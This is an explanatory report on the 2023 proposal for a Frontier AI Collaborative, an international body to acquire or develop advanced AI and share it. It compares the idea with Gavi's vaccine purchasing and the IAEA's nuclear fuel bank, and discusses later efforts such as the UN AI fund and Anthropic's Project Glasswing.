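# The Frontier AI Collaborative: the 2023 proposal for an international body to develop and share advanced AI

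## What the 2023 paper proposed

The Frontier AI Collaborative is a proposed international body that would acquire or develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and give countries access to it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described it in about a thousand words, as one of four bodies that might govern advanced AI or spread it across borders.

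Several leaders called for a global AI agency in 2023, but they had different models in mind. As Nabil notes in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted something like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, which announced the paper on 11 July, Ho (2023) granted that such analogies "can be a useful start" but warned that AI will be unlike particle physics or nuclear technology. Before turning to models, Ho therefore asked which benefits and risks need international management, what functions that management requires, and which organisations could best perform them.

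### Authors and method

Three of the eleven authors, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an independent contractor there. The other six were at universities: Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal at Oxford, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal, Allison Carnegie at Columbia, Rumman Chowdhury at Harvard and Margaret Levi at Stanford. Five of the eleven therefore had ties to companies that would be natural suppliers to a body buying frontier AI. These five knew the sellers' side well, and the companies had a stake in how such a body might work.

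Ho and colleagues begin with problems that national governments cannot easily solve alone. The benefits of AI may bypass poorer countries, and its misuse or failure in one country can harm people in another. From these problems they derive eight functions. Four concern technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as data and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. They then group the functions into institutions.

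A Commission on Frontier AI would convene experts to establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. An AI Safety Project would be a joint laboratory where leading researchers, with ample compute and access to companies' models, would work on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse.

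### The Collaborative and its two objectives

The Collaborative would be a public-private partnership, a body that governments and companies fund or run jointly, often with charities. Ho and colleagues suggest this form because advanced AI is so expensive to develop. The partnership could contract with companies for access to their existing systems or pay developers to make more suitable ones.

Ho and colleagues give the Collaborative two possible objectives. One is to spread beneficial technology to societies that AI development otherwise serves badly. Most countries cannot afford to build frontier systems, and the companies that build them may neglect these countries' languages, charge more than people there can pay, or withhold the deeper access that local developers would need. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, obtain appropriate systems,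 and work with local businesses, charities and governments to put them to use. It would also have to build absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and local businesses a society needs to use a technology. Ho and colleagues think this task is so large that they question whether the Collaborative could compete with other ways of spending development money.

The other objective, which Ho and colleagues call more speculative, is to serve as a channel for "legitimate international access" to powerful AI. Membership could reward countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might also ease a race between states, since falling behind would do less harm to the loser. Its experts could study new threats early and use the technology defensively, for instance to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure. The obstacle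 is that advanced AI is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous in the wrong hands, and Ho and colleagues leave it unclear whether anyone could share such systems widely and still control them.

These objectives require different levels of capability. A health ministry that wants a model fluent in its own language may be content with one well behind the frontier, but a coalition that hopes to stabilize a race between great powers needs one closer to it.

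The difference is visible in the paper's summary table, where Ho and colleagues set the eight functions against four policy objectives and mark each pairing yes, no or maybe. The Collaborative has two of the eight columns:

| Policy objective | Develop frontier AI | Distribute and enable access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading beneficial technology | Maybe | Yes |
| Harmonizing regulation | No | No |
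| Ensuring safe development and use | Maybe | Maybe |
| Managing geopolitical risk factors | Maybe | Maybe |

The only firm "Yes" is for distribution as a way of spreading technology. The two marks of "No" are there because harmonizing regulation would be the Governance Organization's job. The "Maybes" depend on conditions given elsewhere in the text. Joint development to serve underserved communities might be appropriate "in some cases". On safety, Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which could eventually put harmful capabilities within reach of many actors. An international source of safe access might then be worth having. On geopolitics, they hope that shared access, or a share in the benefits, would draw states into agreements they would otherwise avoid.

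Another row of the table lists existing international efforts, and it is blank under both of the Collaborative's functions, the joint development and distribution of frontier AI. In 2023 the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and the G7 were already working on consensus, international standards bodies were writing AI standards, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were restricting exports of chips or chip-making equipment to China. Ho and colleagues thought a planned British taskforce and a proposed American research institute might one day develop frontier systems with other countries, but both were still exploratory. The case for the Collaborative therefore relies heavily on precedents from other fields.

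### Buying or building

Ho and colleagues never settle whether the Collaborative would develop AI itself or acquire it from others. In the abstract, it "promotes access to cutting-edge AI", which could mean either. In the introduction, it "develops and distributes" AI. In the section on the Collaborative, it would "acquire or develop" AI systems, and in the conclusion it "acquires and distributes" them.

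Whether the Collaborative buys AI models or builds them matters a great deal. A buyer can start with a contract and a modest staff, but it depends on what companies will sell and on what terms. Often that means using a model through the company's servers without holding the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A builder would own its weights and could decide who uses them, but it would need a far larger budget and would always have to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Ho and colleagues note that staying at the cutting edge takes significant funding, and cite press coverage of a four-year, $5 billion plan by the AI company Anthropic.

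Their two objectives seem to favor different answers on whether the body should buy AI or build it. A purchaser could spread useful technology. It is harder to imagine a neutral coalition softening a race between states while buying from companies based in one of them, because that state could stop the sale. In the passage on security, Ho and colleagues also want restrictions on the movement of "Collaborative model weights", which assumes that the body would have model weights and so do more than purchase. Building has since gained other advocates. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), for example, calls for a joint development partnership among "bridge powers".

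Ho and colleagues use CERN and ITER, the international fusion-energy experiment, as models for the AI Safety Project, not the Collaborative. The Collaborative is easily confused with the "CERN for AI" that many people were proposing in 2023 because it might build models. Nabil correctly describes the Safety Project as the CERN-like research centre. The Safety Project would study how to make advanced systems safe, while the Collaborative would get such systems to countries that lack them. Their work could overlap, since Ho and colleagues expect that a Collaborative would do safety research too, and say that with more resources it could become a leading Safety Project itself.

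### Where the idea came from

Some of the confusion goes back to the four texts that Ho and colleagues cite as forerunners of the Collaborative. These texts have surprisingly little in common.

The best known is an essay that Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, wrote for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. According to Longreads' summary, *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), Hogarth urged AI companies to collaborate instead of competing, spend more on alignment research (work to reduce the danger AI poses to humanity's survival) and accept some government oversight. Hogarth later chaired the British government's taskforce on AI models. Ho's own summary of the paper, also titled *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), mentions that the taskforce's chair had earlier proposed an AI project modelled on CERN.

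Arthur Spirling, a political scientist, made the same comparison in *Nature* that month. In *Why open-source generative AI models are an ethical way forward for science* (Spirling, 2023), he asked governments to fund large collaborative projects "like CERN" that would produce open-source language models for research. The closest current term is "open-weight model", meaning one whose weights anyone may download and run. Spirling was thinking of scientists' needs, and acknowledged that they might have to be cautious about releasing the results to the public.

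The other two texts are about national strength. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, and William Hague, a former leader of the rival Conservative Party, wrote theirs for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) warned that Britain supplied only 1.3 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. They wanted the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" for public services, and Britain to lead multilateral AI research so as not to be "trapped behind" the United States and China. In June 2023 they also called for a national AI laboratory, which was meant to reduce the country's reliance on Google DeepMind, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory*.

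The oldest of the four is the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, from March 2021. Its chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate technology policy and offer alternatives to Chinese digital infrastructure. Under that coalition, an International Digital Democracy Initiative would fund the adoption of AI in keeping with democratic values. The commission also wanted the United States to host a Multilateral AI Research Institute and pay its start-up costs. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, later made a fuller case for the multilateral institute as a place where like-minded countries could share resources.

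Of these plans, the Digital Democracy Initiative comes closest to the Collaborative's aim of distributing AI, though it was also a means of competing with China. None of the four texts centres on a partnership that buys AI for poorer countries, the part of the proposal that Ho and colleagues support with their one firm "Yes". The texts mostly carry over the proposal's aim of building AI together.

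### How others have classified it

A few months later, Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models by function. They put the Collaborative under the distribution of benefits and access, and the AI Safety Project under international joint research, along with several plans for a CERN for AI.

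Maas and Villalobos divide institutions that distribute benefits into those that aim at unrestricted access and those that attach conditions because the goods could do harm. Their examples of unrestricted distribution are Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Their example of conditional distribution is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. They classify the Atomic Development Authority, which a 1946 American plan would have put in charge of atomic technology, as a proposed international monopoly rather than a distributor. They discuss it under joint research and mention it again under the enforcement of restrictions. Ho and colleagues cite all of these as inspiration for a single body. By Maas and Villalobos's classification, that body would have to combine very different kinds of organisation, since some distribute goods and one was meant to control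 a technology.

Maas and Villalobos also found most proposals in this literature vague about the specific attributes an institution would need. Ho and colleagues, for example, give no budget, voting rules or list of likely members for the Collaborative. Nabil objects that the taxonomy takes little account of the differences between fields such as arms control, human rights and trade, which he thinks need separate institutions. He treats the spread of AI to developing countries as a problem of international development, distinct from the security risks of autonomous weapons. If he is right, the Collaborative's two objectives may not belong in one organisation.

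Ho and colleagues call the four bodies "idealized models" and say that their list of functions is not exhaustive. They also say they are not arguing that their grouping is the most promising one. They do not claim that the world needs new organisations, since existing ones could take on the same roles.

Ho and colleagues are equally brief about the precedents, which they name in one sentence and divide loosely into partnerships and organisations that hold powerful technologies. They say more only about Gavi, noting how it funds innovation and negotiates bulk purchases, especially through advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product at a set price if someone develops and supplies it. The sections below pair Gavi with buying AI for underserved societies, the nuclear fuel bank with offering access on conditions, and the Atomic Development Authority with developing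 frontier AI jointly. These pairings are this report's own, as Ho and colleagues do not tie any precedent to a single function.

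## Buying AI for underserved societies: the vaccine alliance as model

Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative to fill gaps in fit, price and depth of access. A system may fit its users poorly because it handles their language badly, reflects values they do not share, or works less well where they live. The Collaborative would ask its local partners what people need and pay developers to supply it. It would also use its pooled funds to negotiate prices for all its members, and set charges that poorer users could afford.

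The gap in access arises because companies often let outsiders use a model only through the company's servers. A local developer may then be unable to inspect or retrain the model. Companies may restrict even access through their servers, because a rival can cheaply train an imitation on the model's answers. Ho and colleagues offer no specific remedy. Presumably the Collaborative would negotiate wider permissions or own some models itself.

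### How Gavi buys a vaccine

Gavi pools donors' money to buy vaccines for low-income countries. In 2009 it launched its first advance market commitment, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. According to a 2026 post by CGD (the Center for Global Development, a think tank), companies avoid investing in such products partly because a few large buyers could use their bargaining power to push the price too low for a company to recover the cost of invention. A binding advance commitment reduces that risk and costs donors nothing if no suitable product appears.

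The donors began by promising $1.5 billion. Medical Xpress (2010) lists them as the governments of Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia and Norway, and the Gates Foundation, which gave $50 million of the total. The World Bank held the money in trust. The World Health Organization set criteria for an acceptable vaccine, and an independent committee checked each product against them.

UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, then signed supply agreements with manufacturers. Under Gavi's rules, each manufacturer had to promise to supply part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi and the receiving countries shared that cost. In return, the manufacturer earned the same share of the $1.5 billion. GSK and Pfizer, the first to sign, each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, which entitled each to $225 million. They received this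 money as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of their doses, according to BioPharm International, so they earned $7 on those doses and $3.50 on the rest. The higher price helped them recover their investment.

The price later fell, and in June 2020 the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier, at $2 a dose. Gavi (2020) estimated that the scheme had helped to protect 225 million children. CGD gives a lower figure of more than 150 million by 2020, and an estimate of 700,000 lives saved.

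The commitment's own share of this achievement is disputed. The estimate of lives saved includes those the vaccines would have saved if Gavi had bought them in the ordinary way. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) notes that Pfizer and GSK, which received most of the subsidy, already had vaccines close to market in 2009. The Serum Institute, whose vaccine won approval only in December 2019, got $75 million. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (MSF, 2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, calls for a close review of the mechanism because COVAX, the scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines for poorer countries, drew heavily on it.

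A defender could reply that even with a vaccine near approval, poor countries still needed a factory with doses to spare for them, and that ten-year contracts secured those doses. On this evidence, the commitment probably did more to expand supply than to speed up invention. CGD, whose author designs such schemes, considers the approach proven but concedes that only a handful have followed in 17 years. The schemes are expensive and slow to design, and few institutions can run them.

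### What an AI contract would specify

Ho and colleagues do not describe an equivalent contract for AI, but one might contain terms like Gavi's. Suppose the Collaborative wanted a model that could answer health workers' questions in Krio, the most widely spoken language in Sierra Leone.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Possible contract for a Krio health model |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | WHO criteria for the vaccine | A minimum accuracy on health questions in Krio, on a cheap phone with a weak connection |
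| Check | Independent committee assesses each product | Independent panel tests the model, and repeats the test after every update |
| Quantity | Share of 200 million doses a year | Number of health workers served each year |
| Price | At most $3.50 a dose, for ten years | A maximum price per user, with regular reviews |
| Reward | Share of $1.5 billion, by doses promised | Share of a fund, by actual use |
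| Further rights | None needed | Permission for local developers to retrain the model |

The panel would have to keep its questions secret, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass the test without making it very useful to a nurse. Even if no developer cheated, a pass would be weaker evidence of benefit than a vaccine's approval, which follows trials in people. A model can answer test questions correctly without improving patients' health.

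It is also hard to know when such a contract is necessary. CGD's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* separates three situations, in which the government of a low- or middle-income country can buy an existing product, hire a company to build one, or stimulate a market where nobody is selling anything. Advance commitments suit the third, but AI companies may fill the gap without one. In Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report on a school trial in Sierra Leone, one teacher said Google's Gemini model had taught the laws of indices in Krio after a pupil chose the language. This anecdote doesn't show how good the Krio was. But if general-purpose models learn neglected languages as a by-product, a commitment could pay large companies for something they had almost finished, as critics said the vaccine scheme did.

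There may be cheaper ways to fill the language gap. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recommends that funders help charities fine-tune existing frontier models (train them further on a narrower set of examples) for languages with a moderate amount of recorded material, such as Swahili. For languages with much less, it recommends paying to collect raw data. Fine-tuning requires more access to a model than ordinary use does, so filling the language gap this way also depends on closing the access gap.

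A greater difficulty is that AI models go out of date much faster than vaccines. A pneumococcal vaccine that GSK or Pfizer agreed to supply in 2010 was still worth buying in 2020, whereas Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the nine weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. A ten-year contract for a named model would soon oblige the Collaborative to buy something obsolete, and a price cap set for a decade could end up well above the market price. But a contract for continual improvement is hard to write because, as CGD notes, even vendors cannot predict how the technology will evolve. CGD asks whether governments could tie contracts to benchmarks, so that they could switch suppliers when a better model appeared, or whether benchmarks are too volatile for that.

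AI also differs from vaccines in how it is delivered. Vaccines need refrigerators and nurses, but after the injection a child needs nothing more to benefit from that dose. Each use of AI requires electricity, a device, usually a connection, and enough literacy to judge the answer. For this reason, some would apply Gavi's method earlier in the supply chain. A 2025 policy brief on the website of WATHI, a West African think tank, suggests advance commitments for computing power. It also warns that if all the money goes to the largest cloud companies, little will remain for local ones.

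### Cheap models and the price gap

Since 2023 the case for a bulk buyer has weakened in one respect, because capable AI has become much easier to get. Ho and colleagues themselves observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already "outdated and widely available". A developer can now download an open-weight model free of charge and retrain it, which deals with much of the price gap and the access gap together. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, recommends this route for places with few resources, since proprietary models often carry substantial licensing costs. (Free downloads also put the model beyond its maker's control, which matters more for the plan to offer access in return for safety commitments.)

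Even when a model is free, somebody must pay for the computers that run it, and users must pay to get online. One of the Sierra Leonean teachers was delighted to be able to prepare lessons at midnight, but could do so only "when I have data", meaning mobile data. For everyday uses such as lesson planning, the price of the model is probably no longer the main barrier. Price may still be the main barrier to heavy use of the newest systems, and the Collaborative could bargain for a discount on those.

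### Obstacles beyond access

Ho and colleagues raise the main objection to the first objective, which is that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". They therefore expect the Collaborative to supply models and also build recipients' capacity to use them.

The United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity. Those in the lowest tier have unreliable connections, unstable power, little computing and few people with relevant skills, and private investors largely stay away. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. This is a crude measure, since a strategy is only a document, but a government without one may struggle to decide what it wants a Collaborative to buy. NextBillion's *Financing AI Transformation in LMICs* adds that large projects depend on ministries that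 rarely plan together.

The Sierra Leone trial is a good test of the objection, because it used a frontier company's model in ordinary government schools. Google and Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who learn least, enrolled 1,763 pupils from 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Port Loko District. Within each school and grade, they randomly chose half the classes to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic and supplied opening prompts. Pupils then worked in pairs on a shared device, using a version of Gemini that mostly responded with guiding questions and seldom gave solutions, before a class discussion.

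A separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, designed and ran the tests. After adjustment for starting scores, the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, a figure that is high partly because pupils there usually learn little in a year. The 0.26 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

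Not all pupils gained, and those who started ahead tended to gain more. The benefit was about 0.2 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation by which a pupil was ahead at the start. In an appendix, Google and Fab AI report an even sharper split by school grade. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than those taught in the usual way. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so chance may explain part of this. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, which announced the results for Google DeepMind, Ghahramani (2026) acknowledged that the company needs tools that do most for the students who need most help. A body meant to reach the underserved would also need such tools.

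The schools received much more than access to Gemini. Every teacher had a day's training, and EducAid, a charity that runs schools in the country, placed a monitor in each school to charge the tablets and deal with faults. Even so, about half the teachers in the follow-up discussions complained about the internet or the power supply. Google and Fab AI note that take-up often stays around five per cent when people are simply offered a new tool. In the Gemini classes, 69 per cent of pupils used it for the full 12 hours requested, because their teachers had built it into lessons. The results support both parts of Ho and colleagues' argument, that AI can help in a poor district and that someone has to organise much more than the AI itself.

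### Competing with other aid

Ho and colleagues conclude that the Collaborative "may indeed be a viable way of spreading AI benefits", but doubt that it could compete with other development initiatives. To compare a tutoring scheme like the one in Sierra Leone with those initiatives, a donor would need the full cost per pupil, including tablets, connections, training and on-site help, and some evidence that the gains last beyond eight weeks. Nobody can make this comparison for the Collaborative as a whole yet, because it has no budget or list of things to buy.

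Competing schemes do have figures. CGD lists possible payments of $10 billion to $12 billion for successful innovations. A commitment to buy tests for infections in newborns would cost an estimated $39 for each year of healthy life saved, and one for water-safety sensors less than $200. These estimates come from the people who designed the schemes and are raising money for them, and they assume that the products will work, but donors can still use them to compare the schemes. The post is addressed to philanthropists made rich by the AI boom, who might give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Its list includes vaccines, drugs and diagnostics but no AI model, so the doubt that Ho and colleagues raised in 2023 remains.

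### The UN fund and Current AI

The Global Fund for AI, which the Secretary-General set out in the United Nations report in July 2025, is the closest thing to a Gavi for AI. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years helping countries in the lowest tier to reach the next. The money would go towards skills, computing, data, models and a national strategy. It would mostly build countries' ability to adopt and use AI, and they would reuse models that others had already trained.

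The report openly borrows two funding methods from global health. The first is to release money as countries reach agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The second is Gavi's use of bonds. Donors sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once while the donors gradually repay the investors. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years.

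Raising the money has proved harder than designing the fund. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres put the target at $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN India. The UN's progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of the 2025 report, and no pledges. Regional lenders have moved further. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing a joint AI initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries.

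Current AI, a partnership of governments, companies and foundations that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is closer to the Collaborative in form. Its partners include France, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation. According to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, it has $400 million in initial funding and aims to reach $2.5 billion over five years. The initial sum is a little over a quarter of what donors promised for one vaccine in 2009. Current AI supports data, openness and accountability in AI, and its main focus is not buying frontier models for poorer countries. It has published no open calls or grant sizes for 2026, according to Granted AI, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the money is achieving.

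## Offering AI access in return for safety commitments: the nuclear fuel bank as model

The Collaborative's second objective is "legitimate international access" to powerful AI, and countries could be required to regulate an industry or restrain their armed forces in return for that access. Gavi expects the countries it supplies to share the cost, but it does not set conditions like these. Of the precedents that Ho and colleagues name, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is the closest, because a country can draw on it only if its nuclear programme has satisfied inspectors.

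### How the fuel bank works

Most nuclear reactors run on low enriched uranium, which contains about 5 per cent or less of the isotope uranium-235. A country that builds a plant to enrich its own fuel can use the same technology to enrich uranium further, towards the 90 per cent typical of weapons. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called for a system that would assure countries of fuel and so give them less reason to build such plants. Rauf (2015), whose history of the bank Ho and colleagues cite, counts about 12 proposals over the next four years.

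The bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the IAEA raised another $100 million. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway had pledged that sum by 2009. In all, donors gave about $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it for at least ten years, according to the IAEA. The agency owns the bank's 90 tonnes of uranium and keeps it in steel cylinders at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan. The uranium would make enough fuel to power a large city for three years. The last cylinders arrived in December 2019.

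The IAEA treats the bank as a last resort. A country qualifies only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a power station and it cannot get uranium from the market, another government or any other source. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection. The agency must have found no diversion of declared material in its latest report, and its Board of Governors must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning that country. The country then pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to fuel a power reactor, and it needs the agency's consent to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls.

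A promise of fuel is less reliable if a third country can veto the delivery. Some supplier states wanted the IAEA to seek their consent before passing on their uranium. The agency's secretariat objected that this would undermine the assurance, and Rauf concludes that the agency had to buy only from sellers who would give up this right of consent. A Collaborative that bought from AI companies would have the same problem with those companies' home governments.

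No country had asked for any of the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, which cites the host plant. The bank holds about three reactor reloads, while the commercial market supplies more than 380 a year. Most countries should therefore never need the bank, and the lack of requests does not make it a failure. Like insurance, it may reassure countries that never use it. But without any requests, nobody has seen how its conditions hold up in a crisis.

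### What a state would gain by joining

The Collaborative would offer access to its AI in return for stricter AI regulation or limits on military use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain, in which an international agency would promote access and benefit-sharing while developing safeguards and monitoring compliance. However, Belfield's main inducement is advanced chips rather than finished models.

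The fuel bank is limited evidence that such a bargain would work. Most of the countries that could use it had accepted IAEA inspection long before 2019, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires this of members without nuclear weapons. The bank gave them a little extra security in return for promises they had already made, whereas the Collaborative would have to persuade governments to make new ones.

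Whether access could persuade them depends on what they can get without it. The following condition and figures are this report's own illustration. Let *A* be the yearly value to a country of access through the Collaborative, *B* the value of its best alternative, and *C* the yearly cost of its commitments, including any military projects it gives up. The country gains by joining only if

*A* − *B* > *C*.

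The promise of access must also be reliable. If a government thinks access will hold with probability *p*, and can return to the alternative without loss when it fails, the condition becomes *p*(*A* − *B*) > *C*.

| Situation (values in $ million a year) | *A* | *B* | *p* | Expected gain, *p*(*A* − *B*) | *C* | Worth joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models a few months behind the frontier | 500 | 420 | 1 | 80 | 120 | No |
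| Wide gap between the frontier and free models | 700 | 450 | 1 | 250 | 120 | Yes |
| Wide gap, unreliable access | 700 | 450 | 0.4 | 100 | 120 | No |

In the first case, a free model already gives the country most of what it wants, so even perfectly reliable access is not worth the commitments. In the second, the frontier model can do valuable things that no free model can. In the third, doubts about supply could spoil an otherwise attractive offer.

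Ordinary commercial sales belong in *B* too. A country that can buy a frontier model directly from its maker gains little from the Collaborative beyond a discount. The gap is therefore likely to be widest for models that companies or their governments withhold from sale. They may withhold a model because it is dangerous, so the models most likely to persuade countries to join could also be the riskiest to share.

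Such a gap may close quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would match the firm's restricted model within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release their models without safeguards against misuse. Limits on military AI would have to last far longer. To keep its members, the Collaborative would need a steady supply of newer models and would have to negotiate much faster than the IAEA did over its uranium.

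Safety commitments are also harder for some governments to accept than for others. Ho and colleagues note that many countries follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think the standards serve their interests. A government that already wants to regulate AI might need only a small inducement, while one with a large military AI programme might refuse anything the Collaborative could offer.

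### Protective uses and Project Glasswing

Ho and colleagues also suggest several "protective" uses for the Collaborative's models. Besides repairing security flaws and studying new threats early, the Collaborative might use them to counter disinformation campaigns, detect misuse or failures of AI systems already in use, and monitor compliance with AI rules.

A private company, Anthropic, has since tried part of this idea. In April 2026 it decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that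 they could secure their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

All eleven launch partners were American. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners and the US government. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. BT was the first British company to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Most of the new members provided critical infrastructure, and many maintained software that other organisations, including governments, relied on. Anthropic's announcement does not list any foreign government as a member.

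US government agencies also had their access delayed or interrupted. CISA, the civilian cyberdefence agency, received full use of Mythos Preview only in June, two months after the launch partners (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). That month the government issued an export control directive suspending all access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Parts of the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, also lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By the end of June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, while Fable 5 remained restricted (Edwards 2026, *Anthropic Gets Govt Approval to Restore Mythos 5 Access*). By October Anthropic was offering security professionals three tiers of access to its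 most capable models.

A foreign government would have to consider the directive, whatever its merits, when judging the Collaborative's promises. The directive is the kind of supplier's veto that the IAEA tried to keep out of its uranium contracts, and it lowers *p* in the illustration above.

Glasswing also found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them. In November, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed, about 3 per cent of the public findings and less than 1 per cent of the total. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

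The ledger understates the repairs, however. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, it covers only open-source software and leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Even the open-source figures conflict. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an earlier VulnCheck review, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Some of the findings also mattered less than Anthropic's model, Claude, had judged. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws critical or high in severity, but the software's maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that highly.

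Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. AI can help with patches, but not yet reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models of mid-2026 to repair six complex flaws in real software. Both had a low rate of complete repairs. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Still, a Collaborative that did protective work would need to pay skilled engineers as well as acquire a model, much as the schools in Sierra Leone needed trained teachers as well as Gemini.

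Protective work is also hard to combine with using access as a reward. When the maintainers of OpenBSD repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including users in countries that have made no commitments. The more effort the Collaborative put into shared software, the less it would have to offer members alone. It could still reserve some services for members, such as scanning their power grids or warning them early of new threats.

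### The risk of spreading dangerous models

Protective work raises the dual-use problem again, because the skill that lets a defender repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. By June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence.

The fuel bank reduces the risk of misuse by supplying low-enriched uranium, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it much further. Inspectors can weigh the uranium to check that none is missing, and a reactor uses it up. But an AI model that can find flaws in a power grid is already close to what an attacker wants, and a thief can copy it without anyone noticing.

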